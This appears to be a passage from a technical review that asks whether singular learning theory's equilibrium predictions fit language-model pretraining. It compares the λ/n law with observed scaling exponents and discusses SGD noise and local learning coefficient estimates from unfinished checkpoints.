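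A defender could respond by choosing a narrower prior for the little network, or a different region for each training history. With enough freedom in these choices, the defender could fit any result. If runs end with probability density $q(w)$ on a bounded set of parameters, then a prior proportional to $q(w)\,e^{nL_n(w)}$ makes $q$ the posterior exactly. Such a prior would depend on the learning rate, the optimizer and the training data. Testing the restricted posterior requires fixing the prior and the region before the runs, then checking whether the same prior works at other learning rates and sample sizes.

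## Does an equilibrium theory apply to training that never converges?

An equilibrium theory may describe the directions in which a large training run has settled, but it does not explain the run's loss curve. Singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian learner's excess error falls in proportion to $1/n$. In large language models, the error falls roughly as $1/n^{1/3}$. Engineers also stop training these models while the loss is still falling.

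### One pass through the data

Engineers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), mostly on text not used earlier in its training. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models published the recipes for six such models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The team trained the 7B model, which has 9.0 billion parameters in total, for 1.1 million steps on batches of 19.9 million tokens, or 21.9 trillion tokens in all. This was about one pass over a 22-trillion-token corpus. The team kept the learning rate at its peak throughout. It then averaged four late checkpoints and continued training on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, lowering the learning rate to a tenth of its peak over the first 1.1 trillion. Some runs end before completing one pass. For example, the model in *Closing the Loop* (2026) was pre-trained on 210 billion tokens, about 9 percent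 of its corpus.

Training runs usually end when the budget runs out. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a run with a spending cap of $5,000. Its learning rate stayed constant for most of the run and fell only at the end. With this schedule, engineers can finish from any checkpoint with a short decay. The largest K2-Horizon model, with 379 billion parameters, was still improving when its pre-training stopped. Over the last 190,000 steps, at a constant learning rate, its loss fell from 1.01 to 0.98.

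### Which assumptions fail

The free-energy formula assumes a fixed model, independent examples from one distribution, a growing number of examples $n$, and a posterior concentrated near the optimal parameters. Within a single run the model is fixed and the data grows, but the other assumptions are doubtful. Tokens in the same document aren't independent. The 7B model saw about 2,400 tokens per parameter but only 0.3 sequences per parameter, so whether its data was plentiful depends on what counts as an example. The largest model's training data changed to a new mixture partway through. Its engineers also rewound the run 40 times, usually after a spike in the loss, so the algorithm alone didn't determine its path. If the loss is still falling, the parameters have not reached the optimal set.

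A posterior also gives every example equal weight, regardless of order. *Batch learning equals online learning in Bayesian supervised learning* (2025) formalizes this. In the 7B model, by contrast, each step of AdamW with learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $g$ multiplies the existing weights by $1-\eta g$. With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $g = 0.06$, the direct contribution of any update shrinks by a factor of $e$ every 56,000 steps, or 5 percent of the run. Recent examples therefore affect the weights more directly than early ones, although the network doesn't necessarily forget older text, because later gradients can rebuild what the decay removes.

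### Training steps as a sample size

In one-pass training, a network has seen $n = Bk$ examples after $k$ steps with batches of $B$ new examples. Treating training time as sample size is therefore at least correct as a count, although Murfet said it had no rigorous justification. It isn't correct for a fixed dataset, and Cullen and colleagues explicitly avoid it in their work on grokking.

Even in one pass, the SGD solution need not match the posterior for the same examples. Suppose a model learns the mean of measurements with variance 1, and each step moves its estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward a new measurement. If $\eta = 1/k$ at step $k$, the estimate is the running average, which is also the posterior mean under a flat prior. If $\eta$ stays at 0.01, the estimate keeps fluctuating, and its average excess loss levels off at about 0.0025. The posterior mean's average excess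 loss after $n$ examples is $1/(2n)$, which reaches 0.0025 at 200 examples and keeps falling.

Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, shows that an SGD step with a suitably rescaled gradient is the posterior-mean update of a Gaussian Bayesian model. But a series of these steps doesn't always produce the posterior for the whole dataset. In the paper's example, a constant learning rate corresponds to a Bayesian model whose uncertainty never shrinks, as if old evidence kept going out of date. *Bayesian online learning in the one-pass regime* (2026) instead carries the uncertainty forward, using the posterior after each example as the prior for the next.

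No experiment seems to have compared one-pass SGD with the posterior for the same examples in a language model, though comparisons exist for much smaller models. For a simplified model of attention, *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (2025) reports that an averaged version of gradient descent reached errors compatible with the Bayesian optimum, while plain gradient descent did worse. A gap of this kind would appear even if each run were a perfect posterior draw, because a single draw has twice the excess squared error of the posterior average when the true function is itself drawn from the prior. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) uses this identity to save computation. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) halves Adam's error for the same reason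 before comparing it with the theory. That comparison used batches of a fifth of the training set and took Adam's lowest test error during training, so it doesn't test one-pass learning either.

### Scaling laws against $\lambda/n$

If a run never repeats data, the loss on each new batch is also a test loss, so we can compare the $\lambda/n$ law with the training curve directly. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fit the loss of language models with

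$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}} + \frac{c_N}{N^{1/3}},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters and $L_0$ is the loss that no model can avoid. They fixed the exponents in advance. For the Chinchilla models, a well-known family that DeepMind trained to measure scaling, fits with a free data exponent gave 0.28 originally and 0.37 in a later replication. All these values are far below 1:

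| Data exponent | Where it comes from | Extra data needed to cut the excess loss tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The $\lambda/n$ law | 10 times |
| 0.37 | Replication of the Chinchilla fit | About 500 times |
| 1/3 | Liu and Gore | 1,000 times |
| 0.28 | Original Chinchilla fit | About 3,700 times |

The free energy shows the same mismatch. A Bayesian learner's free energy is the sum of its losses on successive examples. If the excess loss falls as $n^{-1/3}$, its sum grows as $n^{2/3}$, while the theory's complexity term grows only as $\log n$.

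The size of the excess loss is also hard to explain. The coefficient $\lambda$ can't exceed half the number of parameters, which is 190 billion for the largest K2-Horizon model. If $n$ counts every token so far, the $\lambda/n$ law allows the loss to fall by at most 0.009 over the last 190,000 steps, but it fell by 0.03. Counting only the tokens since the data mixture changed raises the limit to 0.09, so this check isn't decisive.

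The gap is much larger with measured coefficients. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports estimated LLCs in the hundreds for Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. With $\lambda = 500$, the law gives an excess error of 0.0000005 per token after only a billion tokens. Either these estimates are far too low, or the networks keep moving to better regions instead of refining a solution within one.

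### Power laws from many weak patterns

A network that keeps moving to better regions can produce a power law. Suppose the data contains a long series of patterns whose strengths fall as $a_p = p^{-b}$, with $b$ greater than $1/2$. Gradient descent learns pattern $p$ after a time proportional to $1/a_p = p^b$. The patterns it has not yet learned contribute a loss proportional to $\sum_{q>p} a_q^2$, or about $p^{1-2b}$. Expressed in terms of training time $t$, the loss falls as

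$$t^{-(2b-1)/b}.$$

*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) proves this law up to a constant factor. An exponent of $1/3$ requires $b = 0.6$. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives power laws for another class of models in the same way, by adding up many sudden gains.

A similar argument works for a posterior. With output noise of fixed variance, the posterior includes a pattern once $n$ is around $1/a_p^2$, ignoring logarithms. The number of included patterns then grows as $n^{1/(2b)}$, and if each adds $1/2$ to $\lambda$, the error falls as $n^{-(2b-1)/(2b)}$. An exponent of $1/3$ now requires $b = 0.75$, and $\lambda$ grows as $n^{2/3}$. This account keeps the trade-off between accuracy and complexity, but $\lambda$ is not constant, and the $1/n$ law does not hold, until the model has no more patterns to learn. It also predicts that $\lambda$ should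 rise about 13-fold between steps 2,000 and 90,000, the range that Urdshals and colleagues studied. Their estimates did rise smoothly in all but the smallest models, although the sampler settings discussed below make the size of the rise hard to interpret.

*Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives a related result for kernel regression, which fits a linear model with a fixed set of features. The exponent is $2s/(2s+1/b)$, where $s$ measures the smoothness of the target and $b$ measures how quickly the strengths of the features fall off. It is always below 1 and approaches 1 as the strengths fall off faster.

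Liu and Gore attribute the exponent of $1/3$ to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities, because its gradients shrink as the predictions become more confident. They don't think the data needs a power law. They argue that the loss depends on the amount of optimization, and that it appears to depend on data only because each step of a one-pass run uses new text. They conclude that pre-training may be limited by steps, not data. If so, further steps on old text should keep lowering the loss, provided the dataset is large and varied enough. Since a posterior already reflects all the information in those examples, such a result would mean that one-pass SGD uses less of that information than a posterior does.

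### High dimension and approximate singularities

Vaintrob's objections in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* apply even if training is perfectly Bayesian. One is that, in the worst case, the free-energy formula needs a number of examples exponential in some power of the number of parameters. Another is that if a small approximation error keeps a singularity from being exact even with unlimited data, the limiting behavior is generally that of a nonsingular loss, apart from symmetries built into the architecture.

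One of Vaintrob's examples is a linear network that reproduces a matrix as a product of two smaller ones. The theory gives a simple answer if some of the matrix's components have zero strength and the rest are strong enough to detect clearly in the data. But in trained networks, the strengths fall off roughly as $i^{-0.3}$ to $i^{-0.5}$. With an exponent of 0.4, the 100th and 101st components differ by only 0.4 percent, so there is no natural cutoff between strong and weak components. Treating the weak ones as zero is also inaccurate, because the weakest 900 of 1,000 components have almost half of the total squared strength. Vaintrob reports that the theory then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, but does not give the full derivation.

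The other example is modular addition with squared-error loss. Vaintrob cites a calculation in which each neuron's weights behave like an independent draw from a fixed distribution. The calculation predicts the leading term of the free energy, and experiments support it. The coefficient of that term is a numerical integral that needn't be rational, but $\lambda$ is always rational, so no singularity accounts for the coefficient.

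Vaintrob concedes that worst-case bounds often exaggerate practical difficulties, and values the experiments researchers have done under the name of singular learning theory, but disagrees with them about what the experiments measure. Vaintrob would interpret the LLC estimate as a heat capacity, a quantity from physics that is meaningful with or without singularities.

### The noise floor

The theory might apply before training converges if we replace exact singularities with approximate ones that affect SGD in nearly the same way. At a fixed learning rate, gradient noise keeps SGD from responding reliably to very small differences in loss. A region where all the losses are nearly equal then acts like a singular one, even if only one point in it is optimal. On this argument, volume starts to matter once the loss reaches the noise floor, and approximation errors below the floor are harmless.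 For example, after the little network fits a small amount of noise, its loss, $(ab-0.001)^2$, is only 0.000001 at the origin. At the temperature of 0.0005 from the earlier numerical example, SGD would behave almost the same on this loss as on the one whose minima form the cross.

The argument is correct for constant, isotropic noise. SGD then samples from a tempered posterior, and its average excess loss at temperature $T$ is about $\lambda T$. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch has the same effect as adding data. Engineers do both. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) doubled the batch size three times without changing the peak learning rate, and the validation loss shifted abruptly each time. This doesn't show that $\lambda$ sets the loss floor, because in the earlier quadratic example the floor depends on sharpness instead and also falls as the batch grows.

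The noise floor also depends on how long training lasts. A steady slope moves the parameters in proportion to the number of steps, while random noise moves them in proportion to the square root of that number. A slope 100 times weaker than the noise in one step therefore moves the parameters about as far as the noise does after 10,000 steps. The loss of the largest K2-Horizon model kept falling while the learning rate was constant, so noise had not hidden all the remaining slopes.

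Gradient noise is also weak in nearly flat directions, so SGD may not spread through a region that looks singular. If it doesn't, the region's volume has little influence on where training ends. The sharpest directions reach equilibrium first, so an equilibrium theory is most plausible where the loss is most curved. But singular learning theory differs from ordinary statistics mainly in the flat directions.

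### Estimates from unfinished checkpoints

Checkpoints from the middle of training are rarely at a local minimum, which the LLC requires. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) acknowledges this and relies on the ranking of the estimates rather than their values. Hoogland and colleagues found that their estimates were stable throughout training, and they consider the reason an open problem. They suggest that a checkpoint may be close to a critical point of some loss other than the training loss.

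Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, make a version of this idea precise. They split the distribution of text into patterns ordered by strength and remove the weak ones. If this barely changes the model's gradients and average loss, a sampler run on the original text stays close to one run on the simplified text, and the two LLC estimates nearly agree. A network that has not yet learned rare word pairs could therefore be near a minimum of the loss on the simplified text, and the LLC estimate would describe that minimum.

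The theorem requires the tether strength $\gamma$ to exceed $n\beta$ times the largest curvature, which is a restrictive condition. The earlier formula for a quadratic loss then implies that each direction adds less than $1/4$ to the estimate, and that the total is within a factor of two of $n\beta/2\gamma$ times the sum of the curvatures. The estimator therefore measures mostly sharpness rather than degeneracy in the cases the theorem covers.

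Practical estimates also involve large changes to the network. Urdshals and colleagues set $n\beta$ to 30, so an estimate of 150 means that the sampled networks' loss per token was about 5 higher than the trained network's. That is a large increase, since guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8. Such an estimate measures how easily large changes damage the network, not how volume shrinks near a minimum.

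The LLC estimate can still be useful when training has not converged. Urdshals and colleagues rounded each weight to one of a limited number of levels and measured how many levels a network needed to keep the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, that number rose almost linearly with the LLC estimate, with $r^2$ of at least 0.98. However, their theory predicts that the logarithm of this number, not the number itself, should be linear in $\lambda$. Both quantities also rise during training, which could produce much of the correlation.

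The volume estimates of Scherlis and Belrose don't need a minimum of the loss, because they measure how much behavior changes from the checkpoint's. This change is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum of this measure. But the resulting volume covers parameters that behave like the checkpoint, not all those that perform at least as well, so it doesn't show where training will go next. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened either; researchers have only matched changes in the LLC to known events after training.
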